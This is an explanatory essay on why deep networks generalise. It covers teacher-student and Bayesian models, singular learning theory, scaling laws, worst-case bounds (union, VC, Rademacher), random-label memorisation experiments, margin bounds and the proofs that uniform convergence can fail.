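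A correction might fix a constant difference in error, but when the exponents differ, the relative difference in error grows with the dataset. The network's advantage persisted across the learning rates and training methods that Vyas and colleagues tried, and at widths of 16 and 1,024 channels, where the exponents were 0.276 and 0.279.

With the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first lowered its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. A network is equivalent to a kernel only when its width is much larger than the number of training examples, but in practice the training set is usually much larger than the width. One realistic case is enough to show that the kernel formulas cannot serve as a general theory of the gap, though Vyas and colleagues do not claim that every dataset and architecture behaves this way.

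### Teacher and student networks

Physicists have studied neural networks since the 1980s with methods developed for materials made of many interacting particles. In their usual set-up, a "teacher" network with random weights labels random inputs, and a "student" network learns from the labelled examples. The theorist chooses the data distribution and so knows it exactly. In the limit of many input dimensions and many examples, the student's average error depends on a few summary quantities, such as how closely its weights line up with the teacher's.

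Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical physics of deep learning*, review the models that theorists had already solved. Networks with a handful of hidden units learn features but can represent few functions. Infinitely wide networks with the standard scaling can represent almost any function but do not learn features. Networks without nonlinear units compute only linear functions, however deep they are. If the units square their inputs, a network with one hidden layer can learn only a quadratic approximation to the target.

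Barbier and colleagues solved a harder case, with several nonlinear layers whose width is proportional to the number of inputs, and about as many examples as weights. With little data, the best possible student does not recover the teacher's weights. As the data increase, its hidden units abruptly align with particular units of the teacher, in several steps that start in the layers nearest the input. In a test with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units, such a student had a lower error than a model with fixed random features and about three times as many parameters.

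The best possible student is Bayesian. It is given the teacher's architecture and the distribution the teacher's weights were drawn from, and it averages the predictions of all possible teachers, weighted by how well each fits the data. No other method can have a lower average error. But the theory does not describe how training proceeds, and Barbier and colleagues found that practical algorithms can get stuck at worse solutions, depending on the teacher.

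Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, calculate when a student learns each feature. Their teacher has one hidden layer of k units and d inputs, and each hidden unit is a feature. The i-th feature has a strength vᵢ proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a above 1/2, so later features matter less. A student can recover feature i only if

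(n/d) × vᵢ² / (noise variance + current error)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the type of unit. Below the threshold the best student learns nothing about the feature, and above it the student's alignment with the feature jumps to a definite positive value.

A scaling law follows from this condition. While the noise dominates the denominator, the student can learn the features for which i²ᵃ is below a constant times n/d, so their number grows as (n/d)^(1/2a). Each learned feature contributes an error of order d/n, and the unlearned features together add at most the same order of error as the learned ones combined. The total error therefore falls as n^(1/(2a) − 1) until the student has learned every feature, and as 1/n after that. With a = 1, quadrupling the data halves the error before that point and divides it by four afterwards.

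Nguyen and Barbier also trained ordinary students with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, on a teacher with 100 hidden units and 200 inputs. Students about as wide as the number of learnable features came close to the predicted rates. Wider ones did worse because they fitted noise in features that could not be learned from the data. At two examples per teacher weight, a narrow student did better than one as wide as the teacher.

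This average-case result covers a network that learns features, but it relies on strong assumptions. The inputs are Gaussian, the main results cover one hidden layer, and the units must satisfy a symmetry condition (odd functions such as tanh do). The derivation is a physicist's argument, not a proof. The simulations for the Bayesian student start with the learnable features set to the teacher's values, so they check the equations but don't show that an algorithm could find those features. The formulas give the error on new data, so calculating the gap would also require the student's training error.

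### Singular learning theory

The statistician Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also describes Bayesian learning, but does not require Gaussian inputs or a particular architecture. It covers singular models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same function. For large n, the expected excess error of Bayesian prediction, measured in log loss, is about λ/n. Here λ is the learning coefficient, which is unrelated to the eigenvalues above. In a regular model such as linear regression, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a singular model it can be much smaller.

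The learning coefficient measures how quickly the volume of parameter settings with an excess loss below t shrinks as t approaches zero. If this volume shrinks as t^λ, the learning coefficient is λ. For example, when the loss is w₁² + w₂², these settings form a disc with an area proportional to t, so λ = 1.

A miniature network with weights a and b outputs a × b × x, and the right answer is always zero. The loss is proportional to (ab)², so it is small whenever either weight is close to zero. The settings with loss below t form a cross along the two axes. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the cross's area shrinks only as √t, so λ = 1/2. With 1,000 examples, the expected excess error is about 0.0005, rather than the 0.001 given by counting the two parameters.

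The theory therefore shows how a model with many parameters can generalise as well as one with few. Whether this is why real networks generalise is disputed, for instance in the comments under Lawrence Chan's essay *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* (2026). One objection is that Bayesian learning weighs every parameter setting, whereas gradient descent follows one path to one setting. A commenter who works with the theory accepts this and adds that showing good generalisation is possible doesn't explain why it happens, but expects the two kinds of learning to turn out more similar than they now seem.

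Another commenter doubts the formula even for Bayesian networks. λ/n is the leading term when n is large, but an overparameterised network has few examples for its size, so the terms the formula omits may matter more. Defenders reply that physicists often use such approximations successfully outside the range where they are guaranteed, and that experiments have to settle the question. Even if the approximation holds, calculating λ for the cat classifier requires the true distribution D, which is unknown.

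### Scaling laws

Engineers can predict the error of a large network without solving any of these models. They train smaller networks, or use smaller datasets, and fit a curve to the results. If the test error is 20% with 1,000 examples and 10% with 10,000, and further measurements fall on the same line on logarithmic axes, they can expect about 5% with 100,000. For large language models, the fitted curves relate the loss to the number of parameters, the amount of data and the computing power.

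Such a curve predicts the average-case loss, not the gap. Its predictions are often accurate, but nobody has derived the curve from the architecture and the data. It applies only to networks of the same family trained in the same way, so engineers have to measure again if they change the data or the design.

Simon, Kunin and colleagues list several possible origins for the power laws, including the number of dimensions in which the data really vary and a hierarchy of skills within the task. They think the decisive test of any such explanation is whether it lets us calculate the exponents in advance. Nguyen and Barbier can calculate them for their teacher because they chose a, the rate at which its features lose importance. They note that the power laws found in natural images and text do not directly measure how important each feature is.

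### Learning mechanics and its critics

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues treat solvable models, infinite limits and fitted laws as parts of one emerging theory, which they call learning mechanics. They want the theory to be explicit about where it stops working and to favour accurate average-case predictions over rigorous worst-case bounds. They argue that classical learning theory suited simple models, but that deep networks perform better than the classical theory can guarantee.

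Average-case predictions are also easier to refute. If minimum-norm regression at γ = 2 had a gap of 8 in large simulations, the formula that gives 4.5 would be wrong, whereas no measurement could contradict a bound of 1,000 percentage points. But a proved bound holds for every distribution it covers, while a formula derived for Gaussian inputs may fail on photographs, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

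The best practical example given by Simon, Kunin and colleagues comes from a different way of taking the width to infinity. The kernel limit divides the network's output by the square root of the width. Dividing by the width instead forces the weights to move further, so the network learns features. Greg Yang and collaborators extended this idea to deep networks in the Tensor Programs papers, and derived rules for changing the learning rate and starting weights as a network gets wider. Engineers can now tune these settings on a narrow model and reuse them on a wide one. Simon, Kunin and colleagues concede that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at practical widths.

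Chan reviewed their paper sceptically but softened his view a few days later. He had associated infinite-width theory mainly with the tangent kernel, which he considers beautiful but not how networks learn. When he reread the literature, he found that Yang's work belonged to a longer tradition that had made steady progress and whose predictions held up in practice. He now recommends it to mathematically minded newcomers.

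Chan still regards the strong version of the claim as far from established. That version would explain why gradient descent on overparameterised networks generalises, why some architectures work and which features a network learns. He is at least as critical of the older theory based on uniform convergence, but he thinks the infinite-width work addresses different questions and so has not solved the problems the older theory could not solve. An engineer can use Yang's rules to choose the learning rate for a wider network, but not to predict how large that network's gap will be.

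## How a worst-case bound is built and why it becomes vacuous

A worst-case bound assumes only that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, whereas the average-case formulas all need detailed facts about the data, such as a noise level or a set of eigenvalues. Theorists first bound the gap for a single classifier fixed in advance. They then extend that bound to every classifier that training could produce, which makes it enormous for deep networks.

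### From one classifier to many

Suppose someone fixes a cat classifier before seeing any of the n training photographs. Those photographs then serve as held-out data, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that the gap exceeds ε is at most exp(−2nε²).

The inequality no longer applies if the classifier was chosen because it fits the photographs. Suppose 1,000 classifiers label photographs by coin toss, so that each has a population error of 50%. Each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of labelling ten training photographs correctly, but the chance that at least one of the 1,000 does so is 62%. A training procedure that minimises training error would pick that classifier, which has a training error of zero and therefore a gap of 50 percentage points.

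Let H be the hypothesis class, the set of functions that the learning procedure could output. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017), in *Generalization in Deep Learning*, describe the usual way round the problem, which is to replace the gap of the trained network with the largest gap in the class:

gap(trained network) ≤ largest gap(f) over all f in H

The right-hand side doesn't depend on how training chooses a function from H. If it is small, training error and population error are close for every function in H at once, including the trained network. This property is called uniform convergence.

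When H is finite, theorists limit the largest gap with the union bound. The chance that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate chances. For the coin-toss classifiers this sum is 1,000/1,024, or 98%, which is higher than the true 62% but still correct as a limit. For a class of |H| functions:

chance that some f in H has gap(f) > ε ≤ |H| × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives a limit that holds for every f in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

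gap(f) ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The only new term is ln|H|, which grows slowly as classifiers are added. With 50,000 photographs and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.55 percentage points for one classifier, 1.0 for a thousand and 1.3 for a million. The formula also applies if the makers try twenty networks on the same 10,000 held-out photographs and keep the best. Even without fresh photographs, they can trust the winner's score with a margin of 1.7 points, compared with 1.2 if they had tested only one network.

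### The bound for a million parameters

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, so the class of functions that a real network can compute is finite. With one million parameters of 32 bits each, the network has 32 million bits and can compute at most 2^32,000,000 functions. The logarithm of that number is 32,000,000 × 0.693, or about 22.2 million. The term ln(1/δ) is only 3 and makes no difference. For 50,000 photographs:

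gap ≤ √( 22,200,000 / 100,000 ) = √222 ≈ 15

The bound is vacuous because it is 15 times the largest possible error rate, which is 1. Bringing it down to 10 percentage points would take about 1.1 billion photographs. Sutherland (2025) does a similar calculation in *ERM with Finite Hypothesis Classes* for a 100-megabyte network, which is small by current standards. The formula requires about 28 billion examples to guarantee, with a probability of only 50%, that training finds a network within 20 points of the best one in the class.

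Much of the union bound's looseness comes from counting nearly identical functions separately. Sutherland points out that if one parameter changes by 0.00001, the bound counts the result as a separate function, although it makes almost the same mistakes as the original. A better method would count functions separately only when they behave differently on the data.

### VC dimension

A class of yes-or-no classifiers can label n photographs in at most 2ⁿ ways, however many parameter settings it has. Some classes manage far fewer. Suppose a rule answers "cat" whenever a photograph's brightness is above some threshold. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can label n photographs in only n + 1 ways. The growth function Γ(n) is the largest number of labellings that a class can produce on any n inputs. Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, derives the limit

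average over training sets of the largest gap in H ≤ √( 2 ln Γ(n) / n )

Two rules that agree on the training photographs may still disagree on new ones, which counting labellings seems to miss. The proof therefore replaces the population error with the error on an imaginary second sample of n photographs, and compares the training error with that. For the brightness rules and 50,000 photographs, the limit is 2.1 points, whereas the union bound over thresholds would be infinite.

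The growth function is often hard to calculate, so theorists usually summarise it with the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it can shatter. The brightness rules have VC dimension 1, because no threshold labels the darker of two photographs "cat" and the brighter one "no cat". Linear classifiers with d features and no constant term have VC dimension d.

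For a class of VC dimension d and at least d examples, Γ(n) is at most (en/d)^d, which grows like a power of n rather than exponentially. The limit becomes

√( (2d/n) × (ln(n/d) + 1) )

With 50,000 examples, this is 6.2 percentage points for d = 10 and 17 for d = 100. It passes 100 points when d reaches about 9,300, so the bound is vacuous unless there are more than five examples per unit of VC dimension.

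VC dimension is not simply a count of parameters. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, mention the sine curves sin(αx), a family with a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension. For networks, however, the two are related. The most common hidden unit is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For ReLU networks with W weights and L layers, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest possible VC dimension lies between

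c × W × L × log(W/L) and C × W × L × log W

where c and C are constants. At a fixed number of weights, then, deeper networks can have a higher VC dimension. The lower limit comes from a network that memorises many labels in a single weight. The weight's binary digits are the labels, and the later layers read out the digit that belongs to the current input.

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) calculated upper limits of 26 million to 187 million on the VC dimension of six networks trained on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST. The true VC dimensions could be much smaller than these limits, but Dziugaite and Roy add that the VC dimension is typically at least the number of parameters. A first layer of 72 units, each connected to all 784 pixels, already has 56,448 weights, which is more than the number of images. If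 a class can shatter n inputs, Γ(n) is 2ⁿ and the bound based on the growth function is √(2 ln 2), or 118 percentage points, whatever n is.

### Rademacher complexity

The VC dimension depends on the most awkward set of inputs imaginable. Rademacher complexity depends on the inputs that were actually drawn, and measures how well a class can fit random labels on them. Give each training photograph a sign, +1 or −1, by tossing a coin, and write the classifiers' answers as +1 and −1 too. Find the function in H whose answers match the signs best, and average its score over all the ways the coins could fall:

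Rad(H) = average over signs s of [ largest value over f in H of (s₁f(x₁) + … + sₙf(xₙ)) / n ]

For example, suppose H contains only two classifiers, one that labels every photograph "cat" and one that labels every photograph "no cat", and there are two photographs. Half the time the two signs are equal, and one of the classifiers scores 1. Otherwise both score 0. The complexity is therefore 0.5, and with 50,000 photographs it falls to about 0.004. A class that can produce every labelling has complexity 1 for any number of photographs.

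Sutherland (2025), in *Rademacher Complexity*, derives the corresponding bound, which for yes-or-no classifiers comes to

gap(f) ≤ Rad(H) + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

for every f in H at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Here Rad(H) is the average over training sets, though with many examples a single training set gives nearly the same value.

A related approach, uniform stability, studies the training algorithm instead of the class. It asks how much the loss on any example could change if one training example were replaced, and the gap is small if this change is small enough. The bounds differ in what they take the worst case over:

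| Bound | Worst case over | What it takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, one classifier | All distributions | The classifier, fixed in advance |
| Union bound | All distributions and all functions in H | The number of functions |
| VC dimension | All distributions, all functions in H and all sets of n inputs | The labellings H can produce |
| Rademacher complexity | All functions in H | The actual inputs, with random labels |
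| Uniform stability | All training sets, all replacements of one example and all test examples | The training algorithm |

None of the bounds for a class or an algorithm uses the true labels.

### Networks that fit random labels

A network's architecture may be able to express any labelling, but gradient descent might reach only a small, simple subset of the functions the architecture can express. Sterkenburg and colleagues call the capacity of the full class the nominal capacity and that of the subset the effective capacity. If the effective capacity were low, a bound on the subset could still be informative.

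Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested this by training ordinary networks on standard image sets with random labels. One set was CIFAR-10, whose 50,000 training photographs fall into ten classes such as aeroplanes and frogs. They gave each photograph a random class and kept the learning rate and other settings they had used for the true labels. The table gives their results without data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

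| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

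All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly but did no better than guessing on the test set. Training took longer than on the true labels, but only by a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also trained a larger Inception network on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, using random labels and without adjusting any settings for the task. It reached 95.20% accuracy on the training set and 0.11% on the test set.

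The networks also fitted images of random pixels. They began to fit these sooner than they fitted random labels on real photographs, possibly because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the test error rose steadily with the share randomised, so the networks still learned from the correct labels while memorising the wrong ones.

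Regularisation, meaning techniques such as weight decay and dropout that discourage overfitting, does not reliably keep training within a class too simple to fit random labels. With both techniques on, the ImageNet network still fitted 91.18% of the random labels. Only the small AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit them. Regularisation did help on the true labels, where removing it lowered the ImageNet network's test accuracy from 77.84% to 59.80%, still far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing.

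Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n different inputs of d numbers each. The network first uses d weights to turn each input into a single number, which puts the inputs in order. Each input then gets its own hidden unit, which is active only for that input and the ones after it. The output weights can be set one at a time, in the same order, each correcting the answer for its own input without changing the earlier ones. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 2,352 numbers each, about 102,000 weights are enough. The proof only shows that suitable weights exist, but their experiments show that ordinary training can find weights that fit such labels.

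### Why a bound on the class must be vacuous

The small Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels, with a gap of about 14 points. On random labels its gap was about 90 points. Only the labels differed between the two runs, so a bound that depends only on the architecture, the training algorithm and the images must be at least about 90 points to be correct for both. Random guessing among ten classes already has an error of 90%, so such a bound is vacuous even for the true labels, and a better proof cannot lower it. Restricting the class to networks that gradient descent can reach does not help, because gradient descent reached networks that had memorised random labels.

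The experiment also comes close to measuring Rademacher complexity directly. Dziugaite and Roy ran a two-class version, training a network with 600 hidden units to separate the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. With random labels, the network reached a training error of 0.7%. Matching 99.3% of the random signs gives a score of 0.993 − 0.007 = 0.986, and the best function in the class scores at least that much. The complexity is therefore about 0.99 or more, out of a maximum of 1, and the bound is close to 100 points. With the true labels, the same network had a training error of 0.1% and a test error of 1.8%, a gap of only 1.7 points.

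Uniform stability fails for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is a property of the algorithm alone and doesn't depend on how the examples are labelled, so it cannot distinguish a network that learned from one that memorised. In *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020) take the experiment to show that perhaps we can deduce "nothing at all" about a network's test performance from its training performance.

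### What the experiment leaves open

The experiment doesn't contradict the theory. As Kawaguchi and colleagues explain, the theorems prove that the gap is small if the class is simple, but they don't prove the converse, so a network from a very complex class may still have a small gap. Worst-case results such as the no-free-lunch theorem show only that complex classes fail for some distribution, which may not be the distribution of real photographs.

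Kawaguchi and colleagues add that the gap of a trained network depends only on the distribution, the training sample and the network itself. Suppose training picked a classifier from a list of 1,000 drawn up in advance. The bound would be 1 point. If training had instead found the same classifier by searching every setting of a million weights, the bound would be 1,500 points, but the gap would be the same. A theorist can't choose the smaller class afterwards, however, because the union bound holds only for a list fixed before anyone has seen the data.

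The two Inception networks still differ in the labels they had to fit and the weights they ended up with, so the experiment does not rule out bounds that depend on the labels or on the trained network. Such a bound might use the size of the weights or the margin by which the network gets its answers right, or it might penalise some functions more than others. Zhang and colleagues conclude only that nobody had yet found a precise measure by which these huge networks are simple.

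Sterkenburg and colleagues describe how label noise further limits bounds for networks that fit every training label. If noise makes even the best possible classifier get a share q of the labels wrong, a network with zero training error has a gap of at least q. No correct bound on its gap can then be lower than q, however much data there is. Such a bound can still be informative under the definition used here, although they conclude that it is vacuous. For example, a bound of 8 points would be informative if 5% of the labels were noise. But a bound that shrinks towards zero as the data grow, as all the formulas above do for a fixed class, cannot hold for a network that keeps fitting every noisy label.

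### Why theorists relied on worst-case bounds

These bounds are attractive because they need no model of the data. The VC bound holds equally for photographs and medical records. Sterkenburg and colleagues stress that the classical argument for choosing a simple class is that its training error can be trusted, and that this argument does not assume the world is simple. A trustworthy training error helps even when the class is a poor choice, since a high error will probably show that none of its functions fits the task.

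The bounds were also informative for simpler learners. The bound of 6.2 points for a linear classifier with ten features is loose but useful. For logistic regression with many features, Sutherland's Rademacher argument gives a better bound than one based on the number of features. If the weight vector has length at most B and every input has length at most C, the expected loss exceeds the lowest possible for such weights by at most 2BC/√n on average. This bound does not depend on the number of features, so a model with a million features can have a good guarantee as long as its weights are small.

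Even where the bounds were numerically too loose to use, the theory supported a general method. Vapnik proposed choosing the function that minimises the training error plus a penalty that is larger for functions from more complex classes. Penalties on large weights follow the same idea. Sterkenburg and colleagues, drawing on a standard deep learning textbook, note that the bounds gave engineers an intellectual justification for their algorithms, although the engineers did not design the algorithms directly from the bounds.

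Kawaguchi and colleagues point out that many of the classical bounds are tight, meaning that for some distribution the gap is about as large as the bound allows. Such a bound cannot be lowered much and still cover every distribution. A smaller bound for the cat classifier has to use information specific to its photographs or to the weights that training found.

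## Bounds based on the trained weights, and proofs that they can fail

After the random-label experiment, theorists looked for bounds that depend on a network's trained weights. If fitting random labels takes larger weights than fitting real ones, a bound based on weight size could be high for a network that has memorised its data and low for one that has learned from it. Several groups proved such bounds around 2017. Two years later, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter found that these bounds can rise as the training set grows. They also proved that in some simple cases the usual kind of uniform convergence bound must be nearly vacuous, however carefully a theorist chooses the class.

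### The spectral-norm margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved one of the best-known bounds of this kind. It uses the network's margin on each photograph, which is the output for the right class minus the highest output for any other class. If the outputs for cat, dog and frog are 12, 2 and 1, a photograph of a cat has a margin of 10. A negative margin means a wrong answer. Without constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

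pop(f) ≤ share of training examples with margin γ or less + B × R / (γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / n )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every network f and every positive γ at once, so anyone using it can choose γ after training. A larger γ shrinks the middle term but counts more training examples as mistakes. B is the typical length of an input vector.

R is the spectral complexity of the network. For a ReLU network with L layers:

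R = s₁ × … × s_L × [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2)

Here sᵢ is the spectral norm of the weight matrix in layer i, the largest factor by which that matrix can stretch its input. The product of these norms limits how fast the network's output can change as its input changes. If the product is 32, moving an input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 3.2. So a network with a small product and large margins cannot change its answer when a photograph changes slightly.

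The number bᵢ measures how far the weights of layer i are from a reference matrix that the theorist fixes before training. It is the sum, over the units in the layer, of the distance between each unit's incoming weights and their reference values. The reference can be zero, in which case bᵢ/sᵢ lies between 1 and the number of units in the layer.

Suppose a network has five layers with sᵢ = 2 and bᵢ = 20. The product is 32, the second factor is about 112, and R is about 3,580. With inputs of length 10, a γ of 10 and 50,000 examples, the middle term is 3,580/224 = 16, or 1,600 percentage points. An identical sixth layer would raise it to 4,200 points. The number of parameters appears only in the logarithmic factors, but the bound is still vacuous and grows exponentially with depth.

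The product of spectral norms comes from how the proof counts networks. Bartlett and colleagues replace each layer's weights with the nearest entry in a finite list and count only the entries, so nearly identical networks are not counted separately, as they are in the union bound. Each later layer can multiply the resulting rounding error by its spectral norm. They also proved that if the product is the only limit on the weights, the Rademacher complexity grows at least in proportion to it, so a better proof could not remove the product from a bound for that class of networks.

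A bound that used only the margins would be false. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 10 makes every margin ten times as large without changing any of the network's answers, so anyone could make such a bound as small as they liked. Nagarajan explains that dividing the margins by the weight norms prevents this. R would also become ten times as large, so the bound would stay the same.

Bartlett and colleagues used their bound mainly to compare tasks. They trained AlexNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with true labels and with random ones. The raw margins were similar, but once divided by R and the size of the inputs, they were clearly smaller for random labels. By this measure MNIST was easier than CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs in 100 classes, was about as hard as CIFAR-10 with random labels, and the network's test error on it was large. The product of the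 spectral norms kept growing after the gap had levelled off, but dividing it by the margins removed this growth.

These comparisons suggest that R varies with the difficulty of a task, but large weights do not always mean poor generalisation. In *the paper that killed deep learning theory* (2026), Lawrence Chan describes a counterexample from Zhang and colleagues' study of random labels. Preprocessing the MNIST images increased a linear classifier's weight norm but improved its generalisation.

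### Bounds that rise with more data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested whether such bounds fall with the test error as the training set grows. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, one image at a time, until 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. They then calculated the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Behnam Neyshabur and collaborators, with γ set to 10.

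| Quantity | Change with n training images | With ten times as many images |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | Falls by 63% |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | At least n^0.4 | At least 2.5 times as large |
| Product of the spectral norms | n | 10 times as large |
| The two bounds | At least n^0.68 | At least 4.8 times as large |

Both bounds have √n in the denominator, where n is the size of the training set, but the norms in the numerator grow faster than √n, so the bounds increase with n. Even the older bounds based on counting parameters fall as 1/√n. Theorists had replaced the number of parameters with norms that seemed harmless but turned out to depend on n.

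A different reference point would not solve the problem, because no single point can be close to all the networks that training might produce. Nagarajan and Kolter trained networks from the same starting weights on two separate samples, and the distance between the two sets of trained weights also grew with n.

A larger γ doesn't help much either. Nagarajan and Kolter repeated the test on an artificial two-class task in an explainer on the website of Kolter's research group, Locus Lab. They set γ to the median margin, which makes the first term of the bound 50 percentage points, already no better than guessing. The remaining term still rose with the size of the training set, though more slowly, and it may have levelled off or dipped at the largest sizes.

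The bounds behaved better when training used larger batches, and Nagarajan and Kolter do not claim that the bounds always rise with more data. But in a setting where they did rise, the test error fell steadily, so the bounds would have given the wrong answer to someone deciding whether to pay for another 50,000 photographs.

### A linear classifier that memorises noise

A better choice of norm might have fixed these bounds, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for cases where every bound of the same general type must fail. They found one in a linear classifier. Here is a version with round numbers.

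There are n = 100 training examples, each with a label y of +1 or −1. Each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.0707 × y, so its sign always matches the label. The other D = 10,000 coordinates are independent noise, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/10,000, so the noise vector has a length of about 1, much larger than the signal.

Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step, which adds y times the input for each example. The signals all add in the same direction, so the signal weight becomes 100 × 0.0707 = 7.07. The noise weights become the sum of the 100 noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

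Define the score of an example as its label times the classifier's output, so that a positive score means a correct answer. The signal contributes 7.07 × 0.0707 = 0.5 to every score. The contribution from the noise depends on the example:

| Example | Signal | Its own noise | Noise from other examples | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New example | 0.5 | None | ±0.1 | 0.5 ± 0.1 |
| Training example | 0.5 | +1 | ±0.1 | 1.5 ± 0.1 |
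| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | ±0.1 | −0.5 ± 0.1 |

The ±0.1 is a standard deviation. The product of two independent noise vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, and a sum of 100 such products has one of √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. A new example is misclassified only if the noise is five standard deviations below its mean, which happens about once in 3.5 million examples. But the classifier has memorised the noise of every training example. If that noise is reversed while the signal and label stay the same, the memorised part pushes the output towards the wrong label, and the classifier gets all 100 training examples wrong.

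The classifier's true gap is practically zero. A standard bound for linear classifiers divides the length of the weight vector, here about 12.2, by the margin of 1.5 and by √100. This gives 0.82, or 82 percentage points, before constants. In Nagarajan and Kolter's construction, the length of the weight vector grows as √n, so more data would not lower this bound.

### Why a two-sided bound must be nearly vacuous

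A two-sided uniform convergence bound limits the difference between training and population error in both directions. Suppose a theorist wants such a bound, ε, to hold with 95% probability for this problem. To make ε as small as possible, she can ignore the worst 5% of samples and shrink the class until it contains only the classifiers that training produces from the remaining samples. She cannot shrink it further, because the class must include the classifier that the bound is meant to cover.

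S is the training sample, and S′ is the same sample with all its noise reversed. Normally distributed noise is symmetric, so S and S′ are equally likely to be drawn. The chance that she has ignored each of them is at most 5%, so the chance that she has kept both is at least 90%.

In almost all of these cases, the classifier trained on S has a population error near zero but misclassifies every example in S′. It is in her class because she kept S, and the bound must hold for it on S′ because she kept S′ too. So ε must be at least the gap between its error on S′ and its population error, which is almost 100 percentage points.

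She cannot avoid this by excluding the reversed samples, since every sample is the reversed version of another. Nagarajan and Kolter prove the general result for any failure probability up to 25%, provided there are enough noise coordinates. If the true gap is at most some small ε, even the best two-sided bound is at least 1 − ε. They also show that bounds with a separate limit for each classifier, such as norm-based bounds, fail in a similar way for most training samples.

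The proof goes further than the random-label experiment, which left open whether a smaller class suited to real data could give a useful bound. In the linear example, the class contains only classifiers that training finds on correctly labelled data. All of them are almost perfect, but the bound still fails.

### The two-hypersphere experiment

Nagarajan and Kolter tested whether a neural network behaves in the same way, using a task without separate noise coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, with one class spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a sphere of radius 1.1 with the same centre. They trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on n examples, with n between about 4,000 and 65,000, and the test error fell roughly as 1/√n.

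To construct the bad sample, they projected every training example onto the other sphere and switched its label. The new sample has the same distribution as the original, because each class covers its sphere evenly. The trained network misclassified all of it, even with more than 60,000 training examples. The rest of the argument is the same as for the linear classifier, except that the error on the bad sample is measured instead of calculated.

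Two-dimensional slices through the input space showed why. Near a training example, the boundary between the classes bulged away from the example and past the other sphere, so the network misclassified the nearest point of the opposite class. The boundary usually lay between the spheres near a random new example.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale but has many tiny distortions around the training data. The distortions hardly affect the population error, because new examples almost never fall in them, but they are enough to ruin a uniform convergence bound. Results on two artificial tasks cannot establish that this happens with photographs. Nagarajan and Kolter add that uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

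### Replacing the classifier with a surrogate

Some theorists replied that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, compare the trained classifier f with a surrogate g that depends less closely on the training data. On average over training samples:

gap(f) = [pop(f) − pop(g)] + [pop(g) − train(g)] + [train(g) − train(f)]

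Uniform convergence has to handle only the middle bracket, the gap of the surrogate, and other methods handle the rest. In the linear example, g could be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero, which leaves only one weight. Its gap is therefore easy to bound, and a direct calculation shows that removing the noise weights hardly changes the population error.

Their own example is a learning algorithm whose classifier is right on every string of bits except the opposites of its training strings, with all bits flipped. With 1,000 training strings of 100 bits, the classifier is almost never wrong on new strings, but it gets every string wrong in the sample made of the opposites. A two-sided bound is therefore nearly vacuous, for the same reason as before.

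To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues discard the first k bits of each training string and redraw them at random for every new test string. This doesn't change the average population error, but the surrogate rarely makes a mistake on the opposite of a training string, because all k redrawn bits would have to match. Their formula bounds the gap of the original classifier at about 1.4 percentage points for k = 20 and 0.0013 points for k = 30.

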